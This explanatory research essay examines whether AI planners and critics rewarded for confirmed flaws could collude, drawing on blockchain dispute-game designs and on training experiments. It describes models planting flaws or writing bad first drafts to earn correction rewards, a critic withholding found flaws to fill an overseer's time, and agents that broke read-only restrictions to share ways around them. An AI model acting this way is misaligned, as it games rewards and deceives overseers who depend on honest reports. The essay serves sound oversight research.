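The Arbitrum Foundation added the 1% payment in an update to its proposal, to encourage people to defend the network. Though the percentage is small, the payment could be decent. On the 555 and 79 ETH deposits alone, it would be about 6 ETH, while a defender who ties up the same amount as those deposits gives up roughly half an ETH in interest each week.

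A contributor to the forum discussion *Delay Attacks on Rollups* argued that winners must at least recover their costs, since a rich attacker could otherwise wear them down. BoLD therefore returns defenders' deposits, and the Arbitrum Foundation has promised to refund their transaction fees. The deposits are set so that attackers must spend about $6.46 for every $1 defenders spend.

But someone who checks a hundred results and finds them all correct earns nothing from the 1%. BoLD relies on people with money on the network to keep watch, while Truebit pays critics through its forced errors. Arbitrum has suggested that a future version could include "attention challenges" that reward people for checking.

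An older Arbitrum design compromised by giving half the loser's deposit to the winner and destroying the other half. One reason given in its documentation was that the two parties might be colluding to "cook" the result. Under this rule, an attacker who controlled both parties would lose about $4.6 million of a $9.2 million deposit. That is more than the estimated cost of the delay to users, so BoLD could perhaps afford to pay its defenders more than 1%. However, an attacker's profit from a delay could exceed the users' loss.

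### Paying defenders less for long delays, or paying them later

The security company OpenZeppelin reviewed the BoLD proposal and suggested two ways to give defenders more of the money. In *AIP BOLD Security Analysis*, its analysts red-swan and michael-oz shared the concern about collusion but noted that an attacker who disputes their own result without delaying anyone does no harm. Arbitrum could therefore pay defenders a large share when a dispute ends quickly and less as the delay grows.

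To cause a serious delay, an attacker would probably have to stop honest defenders' transactions from reaching Ethereum. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) illustrates the difficulty. A defender needs to get at most about 60 transactions through in a week of some 50,000 blocks. In about 1,000 of those blocks, the attacker could keep a transaction out only by buying at least 59 times as much space and paying a higher rate for it. If an attacker managed this, a reward that shrank with the delay would pay honest defenders least when their job was hardest.

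The other suggestion was to hold the rewards for about six months and let Arbitrum's community cancel them if it saw signs of an attack. An attacker couldn't reuse the money in the meantime, and would need an enormous amount to keep attacking for that long. The analysts thought this would be easier to introduce and carry less operational risk, but it depends on people noticing the attack and voting to stop the payments.

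### Paying the winner

Base, another network that posts its results to Ethereum, gives the deposit behind a wrong claim to the person who successfully challenges it. If several people do, it goes to the one who identified the earliest point of disagreement. According to Base's documentation, honest people would otherwise find it too expensive to take part. Optimism's *Incentivizing honesty and participation in the OP Stack's fault proof system* gives the same reason for charging people who make claims and using the money to reward challengers.

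The deposits on Base are much smaller than those on Arbitrum. They start at 0.08 ETH and rise to 60 ETH in the last stage of a dispute, and the designers set both figures at about double the cost of responding. Someone who challenges their own false claim can get the deposit back but must pay the transaction fees, so they lose a little money unless they gain something from the dispute.

Base also makes winners wait a week to withdraw their money, which gives its operators time to step in if the software has paid the wrong person. The wait would help less against self-challenges, because a self-challenge is correct no matter who made it, so the software would be paying the right person.

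Paying the winner in full makes sense when the main danger is that nobody will check, but BoLD's approach is safer when a false claim can do damage before anyone disproves it. An overseer who pays for criticism of a plan could face the same problem. An author who wanted to postpone the project, for instance, could plant a flaw to force another round of review.

### When there is no single right answer

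These systems can confiscate large deposits because they can prove that an answer is wrong. Everyone who runs the same program on the same data should get the same result. Truebit has to limit calculations by steps instead of minutes, because a slow computer might otherwise run out of time on a calculation that a fast one could finish.

Few disputes about a plan can be settled this way. In the hospital example, a critic objects that step 90 restarts the medication system during the night shift's drug round. The author replies that nurses can use paper charts for ten minutes. The critic and author could agree about what each of the 200 steps does and still disagree about whether step 90 is a flaw, so somebody has to make a judgement, which may be wrong.

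That makes a large deposit much harder to ask for. An honest author on Truebit who runs the program correctly risks little from a challenge. But if the hospital manager upholds one in twenty baseless complaints, an author with a $10,000 deposit loses an average of $500 each time a critic makes one.

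## Why might an AI planner and an AI critic collude against their overseer?

An AI planner has no deposit to lose, and an AI critic has no bank account from which to pay a partner. Developers train both with reward instead of money, and training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely in future. Planted flaws could still result if four things are true:

1. The critic's reward rises with the number of flaws the overseer confirms.
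2. The planner loses less from each flaw than the critic gains, or shares in the critic's gain.
3. The two can coordinate, so that the planner plants flaws the critic will report.
4. The overseer can't tell a planted flaw from an honest mistake.

### How plausible are the premises?

Some training methods reward the critic for each confirmed flaw. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic picks one claim in the author's text that is probably wrong, and a separate validator checks it. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets 1 point and the author gets 0; otherwise, the author gets the point.

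Other methods don't reward criticism at all. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained a single model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, and then rule on that argument and answer again. They rewarded the answers and the ruling but never the argument, so that the model couldn't learn to soften its challenges. This removes the reward for finding planted flaws, but also any direct reward for finding better objections.

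The second premise is harder to satisfy with AIs than with people, because a human critic can give the author half the bounty. If training rewards a planner only for its own results and deducts 0.4 points per flaw, the planner has no reason to plant one, even if the critic would earn 100 points. The planner has a reason only if it receives some of the critic's gain, or if it earns more by repairing a bad plan than by writing a good one.

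In Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration*, Paul Christiano warned about paying for repairs, using employees as a metaphor for AI systems. Team A proposes plans, and team B tries to convince the employer that the plans are bad. Christiano wrote that team A must not be able to earn more when its original plan fails, so the employer should hire a new team A for the next round. Hiring a new team is harder with AI, because a new copy of the same model is in many ways the same employee.

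The fourth premise, which holds for human authors, also applies to AIs. An overseer has extra evidence about an AI, such as its written reasoning, but that reasoning may contain nothing suspicious if training produced a habit of planting flaws without any intention behind it.

### Planting without an agreement

A shared reward can by itself lead the planner and critic to coordinate. Suppose a developer wants them to work as a team and gives both the same reward, with 10 points for a good final plan and 1 more for each confirmed flaw. A clean first draft earns 10 points, but a draft that happens to contain three obvious flaws earns 13 if the critic reports them and the planner repairs them. Training therefore makes the second kind of draft more common.

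Flaws that the critic misses earn no bounty and may spoil the final plan, so training pushes the planner towards flaws that this critic catches. The critic also gets better at catching the flaws that this planner makes. After enough training they could behave like partners without either ever having reasoned about cheating. Subtracting a full point from the total for each flaw would remove the incentive, for the same reason that a bounty equal to the author's penalty does.

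*AI Mistake Seeding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to directly stating the worry that an AI will plant flaws in order to report them. It describes a single model learning to make easy mistakes to earn reward for correcting them in its next message. The post also gives the main objection, that training usually rewards only the latest message, so nothing reinforces the earlier one that contained the mistake.

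One way around the objection is to train on whole conversations. Another is to train in repeated rounds, with the model writing some of the conversations used in the next round. Suppose a quarter of its responses come from a tendency both to make small mistakes and to correct any mistake it sees. Graders like these responses less than good answers but keep most of them. The next round's conversations then contain more small mistakes, so the tendency has more to correct and its scores improve. If graders value corrections highly enough, the tendency could eventually dominate the model's responses.

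The post presents this as a hypothesis, without evidence that it has happened. A reader replied with a story about a cousin whose school graded drafts, proofreading and corrections separately. He lost marks at the next stage because his first draft had too few errors, so he began adding typos on purpose.

Nobody seems to have described the full version, with a separate planner and critic, in as much detail. Christiano's rule about team A would prevent one form of it, but he did not discuss deliberate flaws.

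### Paying for improvement

Rewarding a critic for how much a plan improves, rather than for each flaw it points out, would give it little reward for trivial flaws. But the improvement is the revised draft's score minus the first draft's, so a worse first draft increases the reward just as much as a better revision.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a bonus of this kind, in a method called SCoRe, to stop models from simply repeating their first answer. Let r₁ and r₂ be the scores of the first and second answers, each 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The bonus is α(r₂ − r₁), where α is ideally greater than 1. If training credits the first answer with everything that follows, the total reward is

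r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂.

Whenever α is greater than 1, a correct first answer lowers the total. Abbasloo and Cheng used α = 10 when they reproduced SCoRe for comparison, so two correct answers earn 2 points, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 11. SCoRe partly guards against this by also penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

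A small fixed bonus creates a similar incentive. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces charts, tried adding 0.1 to the reward whenever the second draft beat the first, and the model began producing terrible first drafts. Adding half of the first draft's score to the reward weakens this incentive but doesn't fully remove it, because making the first draft worse by 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.05 and can still earn the 0.1 bonus.

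Abbasloo and Cheng had seen models exploit this weakness in their own code. Their reward gives a full point for a correct first answer, and it doubles the points for a correct final answer when both the first answer and the challenge to it were wrong. The doubling could encourage a model to start with a wrong answer, but two correct answers earn 2 points, before a smaller reward for the ruling, and a deliberately wrong start earns at most the same.

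When the critic and the author are separate models, the critic can't write a bad first draft itself. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tests a critic whose reward depends on how much its feedback improves the author's response, and one version of the method updates the critic and the author in turn. The critic would benefit from worse first drafts, but the author doesn't share that reward. The critic might still hold back its most useful advice, since an author that learned from it would leave less to improve next time. Training would encourage this only if it credited the critic with rewards from later rounds.

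### Copies that predict each other

A developer can use one model as both planner and critic by giving it different instructions for each role. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested using the same model for both sides of a debate so that they would be evenly matched.

If the planner and the critic are copies of the same model, the planner could guess where the critic will look from where it would look itself. It could then leave a flaw there without sending the critic a message. The planner would still need a reason to help the critic. It might value the critic's reward as much as its own, or reason that two copies will make the same choice and that both do better if both cooperate.

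This kind of collusion requires a much more sophisticated model than collusion driven by a shared reward. The model has to understand its situation and care about something beyond its score on the current task. Using the same model as planner and critic doesn't automatically give it that motive, because rewarding the critic for reporting a flaw makes such reports more likely but doesn't directly reinforce the plan that contained the flaw.

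Irving and colleagues also proposed letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers inside the model as it works. They thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover. Christiano similarly wanted team B to eavesdrop on team A's thinking. Such access would greatly help a critic that is trying to win, but it would also show a colluding critic where the planted flaws are.

### Messages between planner and critic

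AI agents have already improvised ways to communicate. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task gave them read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to post anyway. They used the wiki to ask for answers, swap results and share ways around their restrictions.

A planner and critic could collude through the plan itself, without needing a separate channel such as a wiki. The planner could mark a flawed step with an unusual phrase or a particular way of numbering its parts. An overseer can cut off every other channel, but she can't stop the critic from reading the plan without giving up the review.

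### What the overseer loses

The hospital manager may have bigger problems than the wasted reward. Suppose the plan contains 15 honest mistakes and the critic finds 12 of them. The manager has five hours for review and needs 15 minutes to confirm each flaw and check the repair, so she can handle 20 reports. If the critic reports honestly, the manager finishes in three hours and three mistakes remain.

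Now suppose the planner also plants 16 flaws. The critic reports those first, then four of the honest mistakes, and saves the other eight it found to report later. The manager spends all five hours on the reports and sees 20 real flaws repaired, but 11 honest mistakes remain. If she knows that this critic usually catches 80% of flaws, she will estimate that the plan had 25 and that only five are left.

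The longer list makes the review look more thorough while the plan ends up worse. But a manager who sees too many flaws may decide that the planner is incompetent and reject the plan, so a colluding pair would do better to plant enough flaws to fill her time without making her suspicious.

A planner could also keep planting flaws after the critic is removed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, describes using a critic to train an author, to improve the author's first answer. If such training accidentally taught a planner to plant flaws, and the developer then used the planner alone, there would be no critic to report them.

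### Making one side's gain the other's loss

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a zero-sum game. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning, at the other's expense. If a planner and critic were set up this way, the critic's bounty would equal the planner's penalty, so they would have no joint gain to share.

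This holds up well when the same debaters meet repeatedly, because they gain nothing by trading favours. If two evenly matched debaters take turns losing on purpose, each wins half the time, as they could expect to in honest competition. Irving and colleagues pointed out that remembering past debates therefore doesn't change the best way to play.

They also explained that if the judge rewarded both debaters whenever both seemed honest, the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that the 2018 paper mentioned the zero-sum feature only briefly and didn't analyse the game formally. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines the game precisely and requires the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies that neither side gains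 by changing alone.

If the planner's penalty is limited, its losses can stop offsetting the critic's gains. Suppose a planner starts with 1 point and can't fall below zero, while the critic earns a point for every flaw. The first flaw takes away the planner's only point, and every further flaw earns the critic a point without lowering the planner's score. *RLAC* avoids this by having the critic challenge only one claim at a time.

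The training method can also weaken a penalty that looks large enough. *MM-ReCoder*, like Abbasloo and Cheng, uses a method that scores each response relative to other responses to the same task. If every draft contains a planted flaw, the penalty lowers every score equally and the relative scores don't change. The penalty discourages planting only while the planner still produces some drafts without the flaw, so it works much better before planting becomes routine than afterwards.

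Similar models may also collude because they want the same outcome. A zero-sum reward makes the planner and critic compete only over the reward. If they are copies of one model and both want the manager to accept a particular plan, the critic may keep quiet about its flaws despite losing points. Christiano proposed making the rewards large enough that both sides care much more about winning than about which plan is accepted. It is hard to know how large the rewards would need to be for AI systems. Irving and colleagues also considered a debater that hacks the system so that both sides win forever. Its opponent could win by exposing the attempt, but would have little reason to if it preferred to let the hack succeed.

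### Using many different systems

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and later in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that even extremely capable AI systems won't inevitably collude, because their designers can make collusion difficult. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. Drexler recommended using many systems with different training histories and conflicting goals, and limiting what each one knows and whom it can communicate with. He thought developers would want most of these features anyway, since competing proposals and varied critics also produce better answers.

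His case is strongest against agreements to keep quiet. If nine critics agree to ignore a flaw, a tenth can still report it. Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which some agents did report others for cheating. But planting a flaw takes only a planner and one critic. Another critic who finds the flaw will report it and collect the bounty, but that report won't reveal that the flaw was planted. Extra critics therefore make planting flaws less profitable but may not expose the scheme.

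Drexler's approach has the advantage of not depending on large penalties. It also deals with repeated interaction by using fixed models that handle each problem separately, with no memory of earlier ones. That would stop a planner and critic from trading favours once they are in use. However, training is a long series of repeated encounters, and a fixed model keeps the behaviour it learned there.

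Diversity may be the hardest condition to meet. Ten critics based on the same model are closer to one critic than to ten independent ones, and models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. Sceptics argue that sufficiently capable systems could predict one another well enough to cooperate without communicating. This objection is stronger against one planner and one critic than against the large, varied groups Drexler had in mind.

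### Separate training and separate rewards

A developer can also train the planner and critic separately and never add their rewards together. This removes the simplest reason for the planner to plant flaws, because a draft with three obvious flaws no longer earns it anything extra. The approach doesn't need a large penalty as long as none of the critic's reward reaches the planner.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) describes a speculative design in which a model does a task and then has a chance to confess to any cheating, while a separate verifier also looks for cheating. If both report the same cheating, the model gains reward for the confession and loses reward for the task. Because the model is both author and critic, these rewards must be kept separate. If training credited the task with the reward for confessing, the model could learn to cheat in order to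 confess. The paper also warns that an author and verifier repeatedly trained against each other could develop the same blind spots, and recommends occasional random audits.

Rewarding the planner and critic separately doesn't settle how much the planner should lose when the critic finds a flaw. Christiano considered rewarding the planner either for a plan that sounds good or for one that survives the critic's objections. He preferred the first if it worked, because the second encourages the planner to write plans whose problems the critic can't explain. But under the first rule the planner loses nothing when a flaw is confirmed, so it would benefit from planting flaws if it received even a small share of the critic's gain. This would be the case if the planner and critic were copies of one model that valued each other's reward.

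A critic's reward can favour accepting work without checking it, even if the planner does nothing to encourage this. *PROVE* (2026) analyses AI agents that review each other's work. If p is the chance that the work is correct, accepting it without evidence earns an average of 10p points and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p), so blind acceptance earns more whenever p is more than one half. A penalty for accepting bad work helps only if it exceeds a threshold, which is about 11 in *PROVE*'s setting and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The more often the planner is usually right, the larger the penalty must be to make checking worthwhile for the critic.

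## What do experiments with AI authors and critics show?

No published experiment seems to have tested the full scheme, in which one model plants flaws so that a separate critic model can earn a reward for reporting them. The idea dates back to at least 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described a cleaning robot that earns reward for clearing up messes and therefore makes more of them. Since then, researchers have trained models to plant bugs on request, author and critic models to compete against each other, and single models to correct their own work. The results show which parts of the scheme models can already learn.

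### Training a model to plant bugs

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one language model in two roles. As the bug-writer, the model breaks a real software project, supplies tests that expose the bug, and then weakens the project's own tests so that they miss it. Automatic checks confirm that the supplied tests passed before the change and fail after it. As the solver, the model sees which tests it must pass and typically makes eight repair attempts.

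Let s be the share of attempts that repair the bug completely. The bug-writer's reward is

- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks,
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

The solver gets 1 point for each successful repair and loses 1 for each failure. The table compares the actual reward with a simpler one that the bug-writer gets whenever the solver succeeds.

| Successful repairs out of 8 | Bug-writer's actual reward | Bug-writer's reward if paid for successes | Solver's average reward |
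|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the simpler reward, trivial bugs would be best for both roles, so the two wouldn't need an agreement to settle on them. The bug-writer could change a 0 to a 1 in an obvious place, the solver could change it back, and both would get full marks while the solver learned nothing. Under the actual reward, the bug-writer does best with bugs that the solver repairs about one time in five. Harder bugs would get a higher reward if at least one attempt succeeded, but all eight attempts would fail too often, and the bug-writer would lose 0.8 points each time.

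When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model to introduce a bug, it mostly made superficial one-line changes, even though the reward discouraged easy bugs. They got better training material by telling it to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes.

Wei and colleagues also rewarded the bug-writer for any valid bug, whatever the solver did with it, and the solver ended up almost as good. They suspect that the bug-writer learns very little from one noisy number per bug about what makes a bug hard for the solver. That is mildly reassuring, because a planner that plants flaws for a particular critic has to learn what that critic catches. But making bugs of medium difficulty is probably harder to learn than making them all easy, so a bug-writer rewarded for the solver's successes might have learned faster.

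The experiment shows that a model can plant real, well-hidden bugs, but not that it would do so without being told to, since the researchers told it to plant every one. The solver also had an easier job than a critic, because it had tests that showed what was broken.

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues describe how a very capable bug-writer could cheat. It could add code that fails at random, at exactly the rate that maximizes its reward, and then scramble the whole project so that the solver could never find the cause. The bug-writer would keep earning that reward, and the solver would stop improving. Wei and colleagues present this as a theoretical risk. They recommend tying the bugs to real code and not training the bug-writer so long that it drifts far from its instructions.

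### Paying only for useful bugs

In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed what the bug-writer is rewarded for. They first checked how useful planted bugs were to a solver that had four attempts at each. In 47 of the 63 sets of attempts, all four failed, and in 3 sets all four succeeded. The training method relies on comparing good attempts with bad ones, so the solver could learn only from the other 13 sets.

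They then added a stronger model as a teacher and did not train it further. A bug earns a reward if the solver fails all four attempts but the teacher succeeds at least twice. It can also earn one if the solver sometimes succeeds and the teacher does better. A bug that the solver always repairs earns nothing, which removes the incentive to write trivial bugs that rewarding every repair would create.

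After two further rounds of training, the solver fixed 31.7% of the real problems in the SWE-bench Pro test, up from 27.7%. Liang and colleagues' own version of the earlier method reached 29.1%, or 29.9% when they added the teacher's repairs but kept the old reward for the bug-writer. The difference between 29.9% and 31.7% suggests that the new rules helped, though they changed the choice of training tasks as well as the bug-writer's reward.

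In this arrangement, a solver could make an easy bug look useful by failing on purpose, which would earn the bug-writer a reward. The solver would lose points for each failure, so it has no reason to do this while the two have separate rewards. It might have one if a developer added their rewards together.

### Authors and critics with opposite rewards

In *RLAC*, an outside check awards one point to either the critic or the author, so the pair can't gain from a planted error.

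Training with the method raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89% in eight-sentence biographies written by an author model with 8 billion parameters. A rival method that checked every fact reached 87% but needed 5.7 times as many checks. In tests on a smaller author model, the results depended heavily on the critic and the outside check.

| Training of the smaller author | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography |
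|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| Outside check replaced by random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 |
| Critic frozen at the start | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| Critic trained alongside the author | 21.6 | 4.8 |

With random verdicts, training achieved nothing. With a frozen critic, the author made fewer mistakes partly by stating fewer facts.

A similar experiment in programming suggests that the author had learned the frozen critic's habits. The share of the critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. Fewer errors in the author's code can't fully explain the fall, because a critic that kept training stayed above 39% against an author that ended up slightly better.

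An author can learn from reward alone what a particular critic tends to catch. In *RLAC*, this helped the author avoid being caught. If the author had earned more for mistakes that the critic caught, the same kind of training could plausibly have taught it to make those mistakes. Wei and colleagues' bug-writer seems to have learned much less about its solver, but that solver kept changing, while the critic in *RLAC* was fixed. A developer who trains a planner against a fixed critic may make it easier for the planner to learn which flaws to plant.

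Training can also produce the opposite kind of collusion, in which the critic is lenient with the author. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a known problem when one model writes both a program and its tests. If the model can see the program, it writes trivial tests, because the reward for passing them outweighs the penalty for weak testing. Hiding the program prevents this but makes the tests too general to catch bugs specific to that program.

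One experiment trained two separate models with opposite rewards, one to write programs and one to write tests, so that the test-writer could safely see the program. The first time a programming problem comes up, a program that fails every new test instead of passing them all earns its author 1 point less and the test-writer 0.5 points more, so planting a bug would lower their combined score by half a point. Easy tests would raise the combined score, but the test-writer has no incentive to write them because it doesn't share the author's reward. The resulting programs were at least as good as those from models trained on human-written tests. This is evidence that the remedy works, but it doesn't show how often a single model would collude without it.

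Researchers have also rewarded authors for flaws that critics miss. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), one model changes a correct step of reasoning into an incorrect one and tries to get it past a model that looks for errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a "sneaky" author earned reward for wrong but convincing solutions to school mathematics problems. A colluding author has a harder task, because it needs flaws that its ally will catch and independent critics will miss.

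### Do models start badly on purpose?

The closest test of whether models plant flaws without being told to comes from training them to correct themselves. A single model writes a first draft and then improves it, much like an author who reports flaws in their own work under another name. SCoRe, the method from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gives the model a bonus for improvement. This seems to encourage a bad first draft, but the results show little sign of that.

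| Test and training | First answers correct | Second answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Mathematics, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Mathematics, SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Mathematics, SCoRe without its first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| Programming, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Programming, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% |

In mathematics, first answers improved, and they were equally good with and without the bonus. In programming, they got worse by about two problems out of 164, which could easily be chance.

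SCoRe trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and heavily penalises changes to the model's usual first answers. The second rewards both answers and adds the bonus. Leaving out the first stage barely affected first answers, so that penalty can't be the main reason they didn't get worse. A better explanation may be how SCoRe assigns credit. According to *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025), it calculates the reward for each answer separately. If so, the bonus never reinforces the first answer, and the model gains nothing by starting with a bad one.

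SCoRe's designers were more worried about the opposite problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write the best first answer it could and then not revise it.

Abbasloo and Cheng's re-run of SCoRe also produced better first answers than the untrained models. On one of their two models, Gemma-2 9B, average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 32.9%, while three other training methods reached about 37%. The bonus could explain part of the gap, but so could the half of SCoRe's training that keeps first answers from changing much.

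Models did start badly on purpose in two projects described earlier, *MM-ReCoder* and the work of Abbasloo and Cheng. *MM-ReCoder* includes a training stage that removes the incentive to do this. The model writes one first draft, all its attempted revisions start from that draft, and training adjusts only the revisions. Abbasloo and Cheng checked whether first answers got worse under their own reward. The accuracy of those answers rose from 53.3% to 55.6% on one model and from 27.0% to 36.9% on the other.

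Cho and colleagues also warned that a model paid only for improvement might spoil its first answer deliberately. Their remedy is to give some credit for the first answer, but with the settings they chose, the total reward works out as

r₂ − 0.5r₁,

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that the first and second programs pass. Two perfect programs earn 0.5, while a useless one followed by a perfect one earns 1.

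This reward can still improve first answers if the model is bad at revising. Cho and colleagues worked with small models, and before training, one of them left its program almost unchanged in 93% of the cases where its second answer was wrong. A model that always repeats its first answer has r₁ = r₂ and earns 0.5r₁, so it gets more reward by improving that answer. But a model that could fix anything on the second try would get more by starting with a bad answer, so a reward that is safe for a weak model may encourage a stronger one to plant flaws.

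Sharing credit between roles can corrupt the critic's judgments instead of the author's work. In *PAG* (2025), one model answers a question, judges its own answer, and revises it only if it judged it wrong. When the researchers stopped training each turn separately, the model began to call every answer wrong, probably because that verdict always gave it a second attempt. False alarms are easier to produce than planted flaws, so a model may well learn them first. If an overseer confirmed each flaw before rewarding the critic for it, false alarms would no longer work and planting flaws would be the next best option.

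### What planted bugs do to a critic

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT mostly on bugs that contractors had inserted. People rating critiques agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to look for, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs. The natural bugs were mistakes that ChatGPT had made and a person had already caught. They were generally less serious than the inserted bugs and easier for people to spot.

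CriticGPT's skill carried over only partly to natural bugs. Raters preferred its critiques of them to ChatGPT's 63% of the time, but that version of CriticGPT searched through many possible critiques and picked a good one. Without the search, CriticGPT could be less thorough on natural bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, which had more training. It did beat a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. McAleese and colleagues also found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

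Planted flaws could therefore do lasting damage to a critic that learns from confirmed reports. If the hospital planner kept planting missing copies of records, the critic would get better at finding missing copies and might stop mentioning time zones. The critic's record would look excellent to the manager, because the planner would have planted most of the flaws in it.

The contractors were also biased toward their own work. After inserting a bug and describing it, they ranked their description against critiques written by AI, and they typically rated it more highly than independent raters did. As far as McAleese and colleagues report, the contractors had no money at stake in the comparison, so someone paid for a planted flaw would be an even worse judge of its importance.

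McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert bugs that look more like a model's own mistakes. Wei and colleagues' later experiment is the most encouraging evidence that skill with planted bugs can carry over to real software problems. Their solver trained only on planted bugs, yet its success rate on real problems rose by 10.4 percentage points on one test and 7.8 on another. It also beat a version of the same model trained on problems that people had written or selected.

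Some of their planted bugs were closer to natural ones. The bug-writer could bring back old code from the project's history, and the solver's failed repairs became new bugs for the solver to fix. Liang and colleagues describe another system, BugPilot, that creates bugs while adding features to software, as a human programmer might. But these results are about repairing bugs that tests have already exposed, while a critic has to notice the problem first.

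A critic can also reject bad work for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies of AI oversight check whether a judge reached the right verdict, but few check whether it found the actual error. Their five sets of problems, in fields from medicine to programming, include solutions in which experts have marked what went wrong. The researchers asked models to introduce some of these flaws. Comparing a critic's objections with the marked errors would reveal when it had rejected a flawed solution because of an imaginary problem, which checking only the verdict would miss.

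### Do models go along with each other unprompted?

A planner and critic that coordinate without being told to would be harder to stop than a pair that follows a faulty reward. There is some evidence that AI systems go along with each other in this way, though more out of habit than through secret deals.

In *PROVE*, accepting other agents' work without checking it is a successful strategy because the work is usually right, and agents can learn this while in use. An agent that refuses to accept unsupported work is usually told afterwards that it made the wrong decision. Agents that reflect on this feedback gradually become more willing to accept work without evidence, even with no further training and no instruction to cooperate. In one measurement, after ten episodes, agents justified 55% of their verdicts by citing earlier episodes.

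*PROVE* calls this collusion, but each agent could learn the habit alone from feedback that penalizes caution. The habit would also make a critic report too few flaws, whereas a scheme to plant flaws needs a critic that reports them readily. The experiment is still a warning that fixed models can pick up bad habits during use if they keep a memory of earlier tasks.

The agents Clark described, which swapped answers on a public wiki, are a better example of real coordination. They show that agents working on similar tasks can find a way to help one another when their developers haven't provided one. But each agent was looking for answers for its own task, and none had to do worse so that another could do better.

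Models also give in too easily to other models' criticism. Abbasloo and Cheng asked two models 327 questions and countered each answer with arguments from up to 17 challengers. When the model was right and the challenger was wrong, Qwen3-8B finished with the correct answer only 53% of the time, and Gemma-2 9B only 25%. Three other AI models reviewed 121 cases in which a model had abandoned a correct answer, and judged that the model gave no valid reason in any of them.

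This gives a critic a way to manufacture real flaws without the author's cooperation. Suppose the critic tells the hospital planner that a correct step is wrong, and the planner replaces it with a bad one. The critic can then report the new step, and the manager will confirm that the flaw is real. She could prevent this by checking each objection before the planner acts on it, but that would take more of her time.

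Abbasloo and Cheng's training made both models much less likely to change their answers when challenged. They kept about 89% of their correct answers when the challenger was wrong. But when the challenger was right, they accepted the correction only about 54% of the time, compared with 84% and 93% before training. An author trained this way would be harder to persuade to add new flaws, but also less likely to fix the ones it already had.

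### Do similar models miss the same flaws?

Adding more critics helps protect an overseer only if they notice different things. If each of ten critics has a 50% chance of missing a planted flaw and they miss flaws independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. If the critics are effectively copies of one another, that chance is close to 50%.

The evidence is clearest when a model judges itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model based on its own answers to questions about the quality of its work. Accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve as the judge, and its reasoning became formulaic and disconnected from the problem. Giving the judge the true answer for 1% of the training problems prevented the collapse.

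*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of research on learning from rewards, reports that something similar can happen without further training. When one model repeatedly revises and judges its own work, its scores can rise even as the work gets further from what the user wanted. Neither result involves planted flaws, but an author that can find its judge's blind spots could also hide a flaw in them. A colluding critic that knew where to look could then find the flaw, while every other critic based on the same model would miss it.

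It is less clear how far this extends to models that are merely similar, but Abbasloo and Cheng's challengers allow a rough comparison. Qwen3-8B got 60.5% of its final answers correct after arguing with itself and 64.6% after arguing with Gemma-2 9B. Gemma got 30.9% correct after arguing with itself and 45.0% after arguing with Qwen. Each model did better with the other as critic, including Qwen, even though Gemma is the weaker model.

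This fits the idea that different models make better critics for each other, but there are other explanations. The challengers were told to argue against every answer, right or wrong, and Gemma may have been worse at talking Qwen out of correct answers. Qwen would have scored 68.2% if it had ignored the challengers. It scored 51.4% after arguing with GPT-5-mini and 76.6% after arguing with the more capable GPT-5.5, so being different was not enough to make a critic useful.

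In the same experiment, Qwen's first answer and the challenger's were both wrong in about 15% of Qwen's exchanges. Discussion led to the right answer in only 3.5% of those cases, so an overseer who relied on the author and critic to correct each other would almost never have learned it.

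## How can an overseer detect planted and withheld flaws?

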